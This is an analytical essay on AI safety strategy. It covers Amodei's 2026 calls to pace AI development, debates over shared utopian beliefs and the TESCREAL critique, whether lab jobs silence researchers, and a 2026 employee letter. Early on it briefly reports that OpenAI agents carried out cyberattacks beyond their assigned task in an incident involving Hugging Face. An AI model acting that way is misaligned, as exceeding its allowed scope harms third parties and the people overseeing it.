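In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei explained that Anthropic had always looked for a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly. Its "race to the top" meant showing that a careful company could succeed, so that others would compete on safety. He had recently become convinced that this wasn't enough, and called for the whole industry to slow down: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

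The Anthropic co-founder had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time on alignment. He was not asking for a halt, and he wanted tighter limits on chip exports so that China couldn't overtake.

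Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also backed the call to slow down, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

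Altman's pledge counts in favour of the inside strategy, because protesters would have struggled to get it so quickly. But evaluators who watch a company don't slow it down. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would need government support, and governments did not offer it. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alexander had hoped in 2022 that friendly companies might slow down as the danger approached. By 2026 the heads of two leading laboratories said they were willing, but they needed the political support that safety people had put off seeking for years.

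In November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation, listed Anthropic's voluntary actions, and explained why he had gone into AI. He thought the size of the risk depended on how developers built AI and how societies governed it, whereas people had talked as though building AI carried a fixed chance of disaster. He therefore saw the question as "how" as well as "whether". In terms of Grace's game, he believes a careful builder can lower p.

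The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. He agreed that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thought even Anthropic's best practices were woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy safety measures that won't work while giving them a reason to hurry.

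Amodei gave an example of the race to the top. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz liked this, though he worried that candidates might praise a practice just to seem a good fit. He also noted Amodei's admission that a company can set this kind of example from second place. If so, Anthropic could have influenced its rivals this way while staying slightly behind them, where many of its early supporters had expected it to stay.

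## The view that shared beliefs about the future explain more than closeness

Scott Alexander attributed the friendly relations between AI safety people and AI companies mostly to what the safety side stood to lose from a fight. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought another reason was that both groups want much the same future.

In AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Heninger wrote that he thought AI safety and capabilities researchers both believe that humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for reaching it. He thought they disagree mainly about how hard it will be to align AGI with human values. If anything, the safety researchers' futurism seemed more extreme to him.

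Outsiders can reject every part of this belief. Heninger listed four questions on which reasonable people differ and gave his own answers: whether humanity should have long-term goals (yes), whether those goals should be utopian (yes, with caution), whether the obstacles are mostly technological or mostly social (a mixture of both), and whether AGI is the best way to reach those goals (no). He had no survey showing that safety and capabilities researchers answer alike, so the claim that they do is one well-placed person's impression.

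The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers in San Francisco, has a similar impression of the gap between them and everyone else. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that many people don't want to live forever and that most Americans want to work, so a future of endless leisure doesn't appeal to them. She thought the industry missed this because its communities are so insular.

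### Three kinds of environmentalist

Heninger compared AI with energy. The equivalent belief there would be that society should have abundant energy in the short to medium term, and that fossil fuels are the best way to get it. He sorted environmentalists by how much of this they accept:

- **Degrowth environmentalists** reject the goal. They want less economic activity overall.
- **Alternative energy environmentalists** want abundant energy too, but from renewables, nuclear power or newer technologies such as fusion.
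- **Clean fossil fuel environmentalists** accept that fossil fuels will remain important and try to reduce the damage. They want to remove sulphur from coal emissions, build pipelines that leak less, or capture carbon at the power station.

Heninger put AI safety researchers with the clean fossil fuel group because they expect AGI to be central to the future and work on making it less dangerous. On this view, it is unsurprising that they socialise with capabilities researchers, that their work often makes AI more capable, and that some of them start AI companies. He wrote that he would not be surprised if someone who had worked on pipeline safety later founded a fracking company. Most environmentalists would never found one, because they don't think fossil fuels should have much of a future.

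Heninger wanted more people in AI to be like the alternative energy environmentalists and work towards long-term progress without accepting that AGI is inevitable. They would ask whether it might be better to directly pursue each thing people hope to get from AGI, such as longer lives, abundant energy or space travel. Grace's suggestion that narrower AI systems could do a lot for medicine is an example of this approach.

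In the LessWrong discussion of *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, one reader who thought AGI was a trap opposed degrowth in energy because billions of people would die without the energy. But the reader thought AI was more like fossil fuels at the start of the industrial revolution, when people could still have avoided depending on them. If so, even the AI equivalent of degrowth was tolerable at the time, though it has probably become less so since. Sun recalled an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that data centres and AI produced 39% of American economic growth in 2025. People can survive without that growth, but governments will be reluctant to give it up.

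Heninger's three groups leave out people who want to halt AI development now but still want superintelligence later. They are like someone who accepts that coal has a long future but wants every coal plant closed until carbon capture works. That person would agree with the coal companies about the future, but would cause them far more trouble than an engineer who designs solar panels. So Heninger's shared belief can explain why safety and capabilities researchers get on, but it doesn't by itself explain why so few safety researchers tried to stop the work.

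### The TESCREAL critique

Critics outside the community also trace its strategy to its beliefs, but they judge those beliefs much more harshly. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is the hope that humanity's successors will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future matters more than almost anything else, because so many people could live in it. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and described Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it.

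In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They claimed that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of a machine that is supposed to do everything. Their proposal resembles Heninger's alternative energy, although he was much more sympathetic to the goal.

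Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, sets out four kinds of evidence. One is descent. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote about transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In 1996, leading members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while others worried that the press might call them neo-Nazis. Another is overlapping membership, with Bostrom listed under four of the seven ideologies and Yudkowsky under three.

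The third is money, including more than $1.6 million from Peter Thiel to the Singularity Institute. This part of the digest can be misleading. It lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Elon Musk's xAI, though the recipient was the Center for AI Safety, whose director advised xAI.

The fourth is what people in these movements have written about utopia and doom, which is the most relevant to strategy. Gebru and Torres argue that both stories involve the same immensely powerful machine and that people use both to justify building it. In their account, utopia is the reason to build the machine, and the danger of doom is the reason to trust only the right people with the work. Their example is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warned that the default outcome of misaligned AGI is doom but held that people should still build an aligned one. This would explain how someone could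 believe that AI might kill everyone and still start a company to develop it.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the critique to the safety community. It objects that developers' safety policies reflect the community's calculations about catastrophe, and that companies designed them internally without consulting the public. The objection about consultation doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the singularity, so a reader can accept it without accepting the theory about eugenics.

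The science writer Adam Becker reached a wider audience with his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. According to Kirkus Reviews, he attributes the tech industry's plans to an "ideology of technological salvation" that many investors and executives hold, and traces it to science fiction, including the genre's early racist and authoritarian strands. netwars' review, also titled *More Everything Forever* (2025), adds that Becker sees the TESCREAL ideas as more a rebranding than a new vision of the future. The reviewer remembered reading about very similar dreams in 1992, when it was tempting to blame them on the approaching millennium.

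### Replies to the critics

Many people in alignment think the acronym is unfair because it treats distinct ideas as one, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). A comparison of published visions of the future in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) supports them. MIRI puts human survival first and complains that the laboratories do not take the problem seriously. The investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent opponent of slowing AI, promotes individualism and markets in his manifesto. Both expect a great deal from technology, but they want opposite things from governments.

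*Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a LessWrong post defending the critics' label, responds with the claim that everyone the label covers has nearly the same vision, "a posthuman paradise among the stars" that superintelligence will create. When a reader asked why the critics didn't call these people posthumanists, the reply was that academics already use that word for something else. The defence works if the label is only meant to describe the future these people want. But the dispute over slowing AI is about when to pursue that future and whether anyone would survive the attempt.

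The digest contains the best evidence that the bundle cannot settle that dispute. It includes both effective accelerationism, whose supporters claim that people will die if AI is slowed, and Yudkowsky, who has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres if nothing else will stop them. Becker's book has the same difficulty. It opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality, as Farrell (2025) recounts in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. The critics' leading example of a utopian is therefore also one of the most drastic opponents of AI development.

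Others object to the argument from ancestry. *Against TESCREALISM* points out that anyone can discredit any idea by inventing a set that contains both it and some bad things. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* answers Torres's comparison with religion by saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that doing so isn't sinister.

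Both replies are right that an idea's origins don't make it false. A theory about aligning AI can be sound even if an early transhumanist was a eugenicist. Origins matter more in explaining why the community chose its strategy, because that is a historical question, but the critics still need to show that the inherited belief affected particular decisions. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* does show this, since he said what he wanted and planned to build it. Tracing the community's ideas back to Victorian eugenics does very little to explain why an effective altruist in 2015 chose alignment research over a campaign.

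It is also unclear how many people in the industry act on these beliefs. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* draws on its author's experience of Silicon Valley to argue that abstract reasoning about the far future does not guide technologists' daily decisions. A reviewer quoted by Book Marks praises Becker but doubts that most technologists are as blinkered as he sometimes suggests.

Sun found a similar variety of motives at the frontier laboratories. Some researchers were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, some thought it was coming whatever they did, and some hoped to escape a "permanent underclass" of people whom AI had made unemployable. A few seemed not to mind if machines took over from humans. One man told her he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be running things after AGI. Sun did not think this was a common view. Her interviews were off the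 record, so nobody else can check them. They are a problem for Heninger as well as for Gebru and Torres, because wanting AI systems to inherit the world is different from sharing the safety community's utopia, and people can work on AI to avoid poverty without believing in any utopia.

### Wanting superintelligence later

MIRI is a clear case of people who kept the utopian belief and came to oppose building AGI now. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, set out his hopes with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger. He called aligned superintelligence the best bet for turning the universe's resources into flourishing, friendship and fun. He wanted people to create new kinds of minds and explore the galaxies with them. But he expected that building AGI with anything like current methods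 would destroy nearly everything of value.

Soares thought it would be a catastrophe to give up superintelligence permanently. If humans never built it, he put the chance of their eventual defeat by evolved aliens at 50%, the chance of defeat by an AI that aliens had built and lost control of at 30%, and the chance that humans would keep control of their part of the universe at 20%. He stressed that these numbers were off the cuff.

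This strange argument gives no reason to hurry. Soares guessed that the nearest aliens were more than 100 million light-years away. If the danger is that distant, a pause of fifty years, or even several centuries, would make almost no difference.

Longtermist reasoning can even favour a long delay. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable. Starting it 50 years late would lose one part in 20 million of its value. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain one part in 100, which is 200,000 times as much. This calculation assumes that the delay lowers the risk and doesn't lead to a permanent ban, and it won't persuade someone who mainly wants to live to see the utopia. But it shows that caring about the far future does not commit anyone to racing, although Gebru, Torres and Becker tend to present the two as naturally linked.

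Soares wrote in the essay that he was in a hurry to solve alignment because humanity was already racing to build AGI, and that software is hard to stop from spreading. The most promising solution he had heard of was to use one of the first AGIs to prevent others, which requires somebody to build one and align it well enough for that task. He was not campaigning for a halt at the time, but MIRI later called for one. For that shift, Soares had to change his estimate of which plan was more likely to work, but he didn't have to change his case for wanting superintelligence eventually.

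### What each explanation predicts

Cutting people's social and financial ties to the laboratories should make little difference to their strategies if those strategies depend on their beliefs. If they depend on the ties, people with the same beliefs but fewer ties should behave differently.

| What happens | If beliefs decide strategy | If ties decide strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher loses her job and friends at a laboratory, but her views about AI stay the same | She keeps her strategy | She becomes readier to support a slowdown |
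| She stays, but concludes that alignment is much harder than she thought | She becomes readier to support a slowdown | She changes little |
| A campaigner who never wanted AGI makes friends at the laboratories | He opposes them as openly as before | He becomes quieter |

Identity is harder to separate from belief. A person who sees herself as a futurist still does after leaving a laboratory, and she probably believes in a technological utopia as well. Her response to new arguments should show which of the two guides her. If it is belief, strong evidence that alignment is too hard to solve in time should move her fairly quickly towards a slowdown. If her self-image is in the way, she will probably accept the evidence but look for another reason to keep the plan. Yudkowsky says he did this in the late 1990s, but he changed course in 2002 while staying in the same circle, which favours belief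 over ties as an explanation.

Belief and ties also cause each other. Heninger argues that belief leads to ties, because people who want the same future end up at the same parties. They may then hear mostly from people who agree with them, as Sun suggested, and become surer that AGI is the best route. Shared belief may also have created friendships that then kept people quiet. In that case, belief would be the original cause, but cutting the ties would still change what people did.

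Much of the evidence for the TESCREAL critique therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Overlapping memberships and shared funders might show that people believe the same things, or that they depend on each other. *Whose Safety?* cites researchers who define the AI safety community by its shared commitments, its methods and its overlapping funding networks. This definition describes the community well, but it includes both possible causes.

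The two explanations lead to different proposals for changing the community. Elmore wants people to keep their distance from the companies, while Heninger wants more of them to question whether AGI is the best way to a good future. If Heninger is right, a researcher who cuts her ties to the companies but still thinks only AGI will cure ageing is still under pressure to want AGI soon.

Shared utopianism probably explains the early community better than the present one. *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people in AI safety have talked less about utopia as AI has advanced. Some now expect extinction and concentrate on preventing it, and machine learning researchers have concrete systems to study. People in policy avoid the subject because they don't want to look weird, so their silence doesn't show that they have stopped believing in utopia. To find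 out, someone would have to ask people privately what future they want and how hard they think alignment is, then compare the answers with their ties to AI labs.

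## Whether working at or with a laboratory changes what people say in public

Safety researchers at frontier laboratories have the community's closest ties to these companies and the most to lose by embarrassing an employer. Few of them publicly call for a halt to AI development. The job may have changed what they believe or only what they say, or people who wanted a halt may never have applied.

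Self-selection alone can produce a large gap in opinion between researchers inside and outside the laboratories. Suppose 50 of 100 safety researchers favour a ban on AGI. Ten of those supporters and 40 of the 50 opponents take laboratory jobs. Support for a ban is then 20% inside the laboratories and 80% outside, though nobody has changed their mind or kept quiet. If five of the ten supporters inside say nothing in public, visible support there drops to 10%. The visible gap is then 70 percentage points, of which silence accounts for only 10.

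Nobody seems to have collected real figures of this kind. The best evidence is what people at the laboratories have written about their own position, much of it in one long argument on LessWrong.

### The request to speak up

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, posted on 19 September, Buteau and Bagiński (2025) addressed people who had joined laboratories to reduce the risk of extinction but would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. They argued that these people should say so publicly, and that those with influence should press their employers to allow this without retaliation. They also argued that everyone else in the community should praise staff who spoke out and be deeply sceptical about the motives of those who joined a laboratory but stayed silent.

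They did not ask anyone to resign, or to make one company slow down alone. A researcher could tell her colleagues that she would race alongside them until the outside world stopped every company, and that she hoped it would. Buteau thought this was more loyal to the company than nagging it to accept burdens that its rivals avoided. In an anonymised dialogue that he said resembled many of his conversations with friends, the friend accepts this logic but answers that "the vibes are all wrong". The friend expects to lose standing with colleagues and perhaps a job. One side of the dispute wrote the dialogue, so it can't show how common this fear is.

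Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied under the post that he would not do what it asked. He didn't think a ban was remotely achievable politically, and he expected governments to implement one badly if they tried. He also didn't think alignment was so hard that every plan within the current approach was doomed. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He asked readers to remember that he might simply disagree before concluding that the job had corrupted him.

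But he also thought speaking out would be a mistake even if he did agree. Either nobody would notice, or people inside the laboratory would resent the trouble it might cause and he would lose influence there. He worried that senior figures might come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers".

He described similar limits on interviews. He expected any large company to let employees speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only while it trusted them not to generate hostile headlines. An employee who broke that trust would probably lose permission, and one who kept giving inflammatory interviews against instructions might lose the job. In interviews that were not purely technical, he said only true things but avoided subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile. He admitted that people who took a recent podcast appearance of his as his full opinion might draw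 some wrong conclusions, which made him sad, but he thought it was worth it.

This is good evidence that employment affects speech, because Nanda was describing and defending his own behaviour. It doesn't show that he secretly wanted a ban, since he had just explained why he didn't. His job seems to have made him more careful about how he expressed his view, but that view would have kept him from signing up to a ban anyway.

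### Whether silence misleads policymakers

Nate Soares of MIRI, who had just co-written a book calling for a halt, argued the point with Nanda. He thought many policymakers were unsure whether the race to superintelligence and its dangers were real, partly because people at the laboratories never said the world would be better off without the race. Officials who hear that AI carries "lots of risk" can assume that the speaker has the problem under control. That would be harder to assume if the speaker asked them to shut down every AI company, including the speaker's own. Soares said he had heard this kind of reaction from several elected officials.

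Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking out would help, because someone as eminent as Hinton had already done so and the heads of the laboratories had not asked anyone to stop them. He said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 of the laboratories' thousands of employees were willing to speak out. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard but thought 12 respected people at one company could affect what their colleagues felt able to say, and eventually what the company's leaders could say.

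They disagreed less about what people should do inside a company. Nanda thought an internal memo, or sharing examples of alarming AI behaviour with colleagues, would do more good and carry less risk than a public statement. Soares accepted that this was probably better for a little-known researcher. He mainly objected to podcasts in which alignment researchers sound cheerful about their work and never mention that they think the whole situation is reckless. He suggested that they say so briefly each time, in a friendly tone, then return to the technical discussion. If a company withdrew a researcher's permission to speak over such a remark, he thought it would be using alignment research to make the race look respectable, and the researcher should probably work elsewhere.

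Nanda answered that this reads too much into a press office. Its staff have to protect the company's image, he said, and are mostly not the people he hoped to influence, who decide how to train a model. That is a fair description of large companies, and he knows his own employer better than Soares does. But his answer is about what Google is like inside, which doesn't help an official who has heard only the podcast.

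Both could be right about the effects they describe. A researcher who speaks out alone may suffer for it and change nothing, while a hundred speaking together might change a great deal with little harm to any of them. So each researcher has good reason to stay quiet, even if all of them would prefer to speak.

A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind said in the same discussion that they had once agreed with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. They remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind. At one point they hardly minded whether they stayed at OpenAI, yet they were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them. Looking back, they often could not find anything concrete that had been worth fearing. Looking only for rules or threats would therefore miss this kind of pressure.

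The same person came to favour public honesty after leaving, which might also be a sign that the job had shaped their beliefs. They instead attributed the change to a theory they had developed about how organisations handle reputational risk. According to this theory, hardly anyone acts on their own opinion because nearly everyone is watching what everyone else seems to think, and a few people who speak honestly can have a large effect. The person may have needed some distance from the laboratories to see this, or they may have been able to work it out anywhere.

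### Others who answered

Replies from staff at other laboratories show that the job doesn't always silence people. An Anthropic capabilities researcher wrote that Earth's approach to AI was "incredibly reckless". The researcher was about 70% confident that a global moratorium on all AI capabilities progress for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement on the status quo, provided it also covered improvements in hardware and algorithms. The researcher would probably prefer to slow progress by a factor of five to ten, with the option of a pause.

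The same researcher regularly said such things inside Anthropic and did not find that it hurt them much socially, though it might at other laboratories. Doing capabilities research had apparently not changed the researcher's view that the world should stop it, or kept them from saying so to colleagues and strangers. But the researcher was not advocating for a moratorium in 2025, preferring to prepare for a later push if some alarming event made the public more ready for one. They justified their capabilities work by the influence it gave Anthropic.

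OpenAI employees held a wide range of views. One had said repeatedly, and was happy to say again, that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to keep it from killing everyone seemed really bad, and wished people "could coordinate to not do that". Another opposed any ban or pause but wanted OpenAI to have a culture in which staff felt free to call for one. A third felt good about speeding up capabilities. They took the danger from superintelligence seriously but thought the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny. They thought a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up for use once the pause ended, but they would welcome a ban in advance on dangerous kinds of superintelligence.

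If this last employee never calls for a pause, fear is not needed to explain it. But a comment cannot show whether the employee thought the same before joining OpenAI. Nanda suggested that self-selection is likely. People who see a ban as the top priority have little reason to take a laboratory job, he wrote, and people who prefer gradual improvements have good reason to protect their influence once inside. The Anthropic researcher is an exception to this tendency.

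Readers also disagreed about how strong the OpenAI employee's wish for coordination was. Nanda thought it was much weaker than what Buteau and Bagiński wanted, because even someone who strongly opposed a government ban could agree with it. Another reader thought the employee had clearly meant that companies should not be racing now and that stopping was worth a substantial sacrifice. People who know the employee's opinions from elsewhere might read the sentence as a call to stop, but an official without that background might not.

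Several commenters disliked the pressure on laboratory staff to speak out. One called the proposed scepticism about silent staff a "threat by proxy", since it would cost them other people's respect. Another predicted that if speaking out became the norm, people would soon feel pushed into statements more extreme than their real views. Buteau denied that withholding admiration was a threat. Still, a laboratory employee with friends in the safety community would have two audiences to please, so a public call for a ban could be as much a response to social pressure as silence.

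### Private beliefs and public requests

Leahy and Alfour (2023) had already charged, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, that people in AI safety favoured a halt privately but asked for less in public. They could name only two people who had clearly and consistently called for a stop in public, Yudkowsky and Soares. They also complained that supporters of responsible scaling policies, conditional rules of the kind Anthropic had just adopted, made a moratorium look extreme by presenting these policies as a sensible middle way.

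They criticized Paul Christiano most sharply, calling his silence the loudest, though he had left OpenAI by then and had written publicly about a pause. He wrote that if the world were united around reducing catastrophic risk, a global, long-lasting and well-enforced pause could reduce it significantly further, and that such a pause should cover the production of some computing hardware. He added that the world was not united, that a pause would have other significant drawbacks, and that it was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He presented such a pause as the ideal policy but worked on a weaker one that he thought companies might accept.

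It is hard to call that lying. Leahy and Alfour could still object that officials notice what a well-known expert works on and don't read his caveats. But Christiano was not working at a laboratory at the time, so a job there can't explain his caution. Other kinds of ties might explain it, or he may have been giving an honest guess about what was possible.

At least one company restricted criticism by contract. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements also forbade signers from mentioning that they existed. Kokotajlo, who later described the peer pressure he had felt at OpenAI, had refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI then released former employees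 from the promise, unless it had also promised not to criticise them.

Such a contract changes what people say, and we can see this without guessing at anyone's motives. It also undermines a useful test of whether a job keeps people quiet, which is to check whether they say more after they leave. If a researcher left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing, observers could not tell whether they had nothing to say or had signed the agreement, because the agreement itself was secret.

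### Who would sign a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies to sign. None of them did, though Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which said the risk should be a global priority but did not ask anyone to stop building anything.

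Tegmark concluded that the safety community had split into one camp that wanted to race to superintelligence safely and another that didn't want to race. He added that being paid by a frontier company does not determine which camp a person is in. Someone at one of the top companies had told him that he would sign if he weren't afraid it would hurt his career.

An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark thought this fear was misplaced, at least at OpenAI. The employee would not sign, but encouraged any colleague who wanted to and did not believe they would suffer for it. The employee suggested asking colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. As far as the employee knew, those colleagues had met no pushback. OpenAI had opposed the bill, so they had publicly contradicted their employer, and their experience is better evidence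 than a general assurance. However, the report of that experience is second-hand, from someone who did not want to sign. The person who spoke to Tegmark may also have worked elsewhere, or have worried about promotions and invitations rather than formal punishment.

The OpenAI employee had reasons for refusing that were unrelated to fear. In the employee's view, nobody agreed on what "superintelligence" meant or how to distinguish work on it from other AI research, and a prohibition might drive the work into secret. Another commenter, who had signed in 2023, liked the part about scientific agreement but thought public opinion was a bad way to make a critical decision. One person who did sign then received an announcement that urged people to "take our future back from Big Tech", and suspected that this kind of language would put off undecided employees of large technology companies. A critic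 of Tegmark's division into two camps wanted global coordination, as well as safety research in case coordination failed, and thought that a relatively responsible company should not stop alone. Someone with that view might refuse to sign without wanting a race.

Researchers outside the laboratories also decline to sign statements they agree with. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, a follow-up to the September post, lists the reasons people gave for not endorsing a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence, which the organisers had sent mostly to safety researchers outside the frontier companies. Some wanted different wording or a mention of their own main concern. Some worried that nobody could ever lift the ban. Others thought they were not really experts, preferred to stick to facts rather than policy, did not want to put themselves forward, or thought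 the community should save its limited political capital for after a catastrophe.

These reasons provide a rough baseline for judging the ones given at the laboratories. If independent researchers decline to sign because of awkward wording and political caution, some laboratory employees surely do too, so a critic can't attribute every missing signature to the employer. But the organisers did not publish how many people declined in each group, so the added effect of working at a laboratory could be large or close to zero.

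An offer Tegmark made to company employees could help measure this. He invited them to email him a promise to sign the statement if a number of colleagues they chose also signed. Someone who would sign with ten colleagues but not alone agrees with the statement and is afraid of being conspicuous, while someone who would not sign however many colleagues did disagrees with it. Counting these promises at each company would separate fear from disagreement better than anything either side produced in the LessWrong argument.

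### Interviews and polls

Surveys can offer anonymity to people who would not sign a public statement, but those that have asked the safety community about slowing AI are small. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, mostly in the first year after ChatGPT made AI a public issue.

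The interviewer asked each safety expert whether the community had made any big mistakes, and there was no consensus. Some said it had contributed to a race by supporting the leading AGI companies, while others said it had called for an unhelpful pause. Some thought it had historically ignored policy, and some thought it had put people off with weird or extreme views.

The interviewer reported views by theme rather than by employer. With only 17 participants, even a breakdown by employer would have compared very small groups. The interviewer also warned that the sample was not representative. Nobody from MIRI took part, though the interviewer had asked several people there. MIRI's staff were among the most likely to favour a halt, so their absence probably makes the community look more hostile to a pause than it was.

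An Effective Altruism Forum user ran a poll that asked more directly about policy. It drew 39 votes:

| Preferred policy | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US laboratory | 5% |

Denkenberger had guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists would oppose a pause. About two in five of these voters wanted either to pause now or never to build AGI, and another fifth would pause under some condition. If the voters are representative of the movement, the guess was roughly right about an immediate pause but wrong about pauses in general.

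A critic who thought effective altruism was on the wrong side said that the poll's voters included no large donors and nobody representing Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours. The critic blamed investments in Anthropic and wishful thinking for the views of those with influence. But the poll can't show the views of people who didn't vote. If ordinary members favour a pause more than leaders do, closeness to the laboratories could be the reason, but so could better information or the kind of person who becomes a leader.

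### The 2026 letter

In July 2026, more laboratory employees spoke up about the pace of AI than anyone in the 2025 exchange had suggested was possible. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signers on 28 July, and the count reached 1,224 by the next day. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

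*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees at the biggest AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would allow people to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It said that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It also said that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. This request was more limited than the one described by Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, which said the employees were urging the US government to slow AI down.

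A pause would require someone to decide which work must stop and when, what would allow it to restart, and how to catch cheats. The signers left all of this open. They did not ask any company to do less, nor did they name a level of danger at which one should. They also didn't specify the tools for a slowdown, though one across several countries would presumably need some way to check what rivals were training. People who want a halt tomorrow and people who hope never to use the tools could both sign.

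Both kinds of people probably signed the letter. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, valued the letter mainly for making it widely known that coordination might be necessary. He wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

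In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz called the frontier lab employees' letter the most important open letter in years. He admired the organisers for separating preparation from action, for talking about "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown, and for not spelling out the danger of extinction. He thought they had asked for about as much as they could without losing signers. The choice of "pacing" recalls Grace's colleagues, who would discuss differential progress but winced at slowing down. The letter can't show whether they were reacting to the wording, because the organisers softened the request as well as the language.

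The companies had little to object to. Nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had publicly raised the idea of "a global coordination mechanism" (quoted in Scientific American) to slow or even pause AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company also planned to organise a debate about how to verify a slowdown. When the letter came out, Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. On the same day, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Gold wrote that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

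| Statement | What signers supported | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, 2023 | Treating the risk as a global priority | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Prohibiting its development until two conditions hold | No chief executive of a US frontier company signed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Developing tools that could slow automated AI development | Amodei signed; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

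Company leaders signed or endorsed the two statements that would not have stopped their companies from doing anything, so their employees' signatures on those statements are a weak test of whether a job restrains speech. An Anthropic researcher who signed in 2026 was agreeing with her chief executive, while one who signed in 2025 would have been asking the government to prohibit what the company was working towards. The Meta employees' signatures are slightly better evidence because their employer said nothing, but declining to comment is not the same as telling staff to keep quiet.

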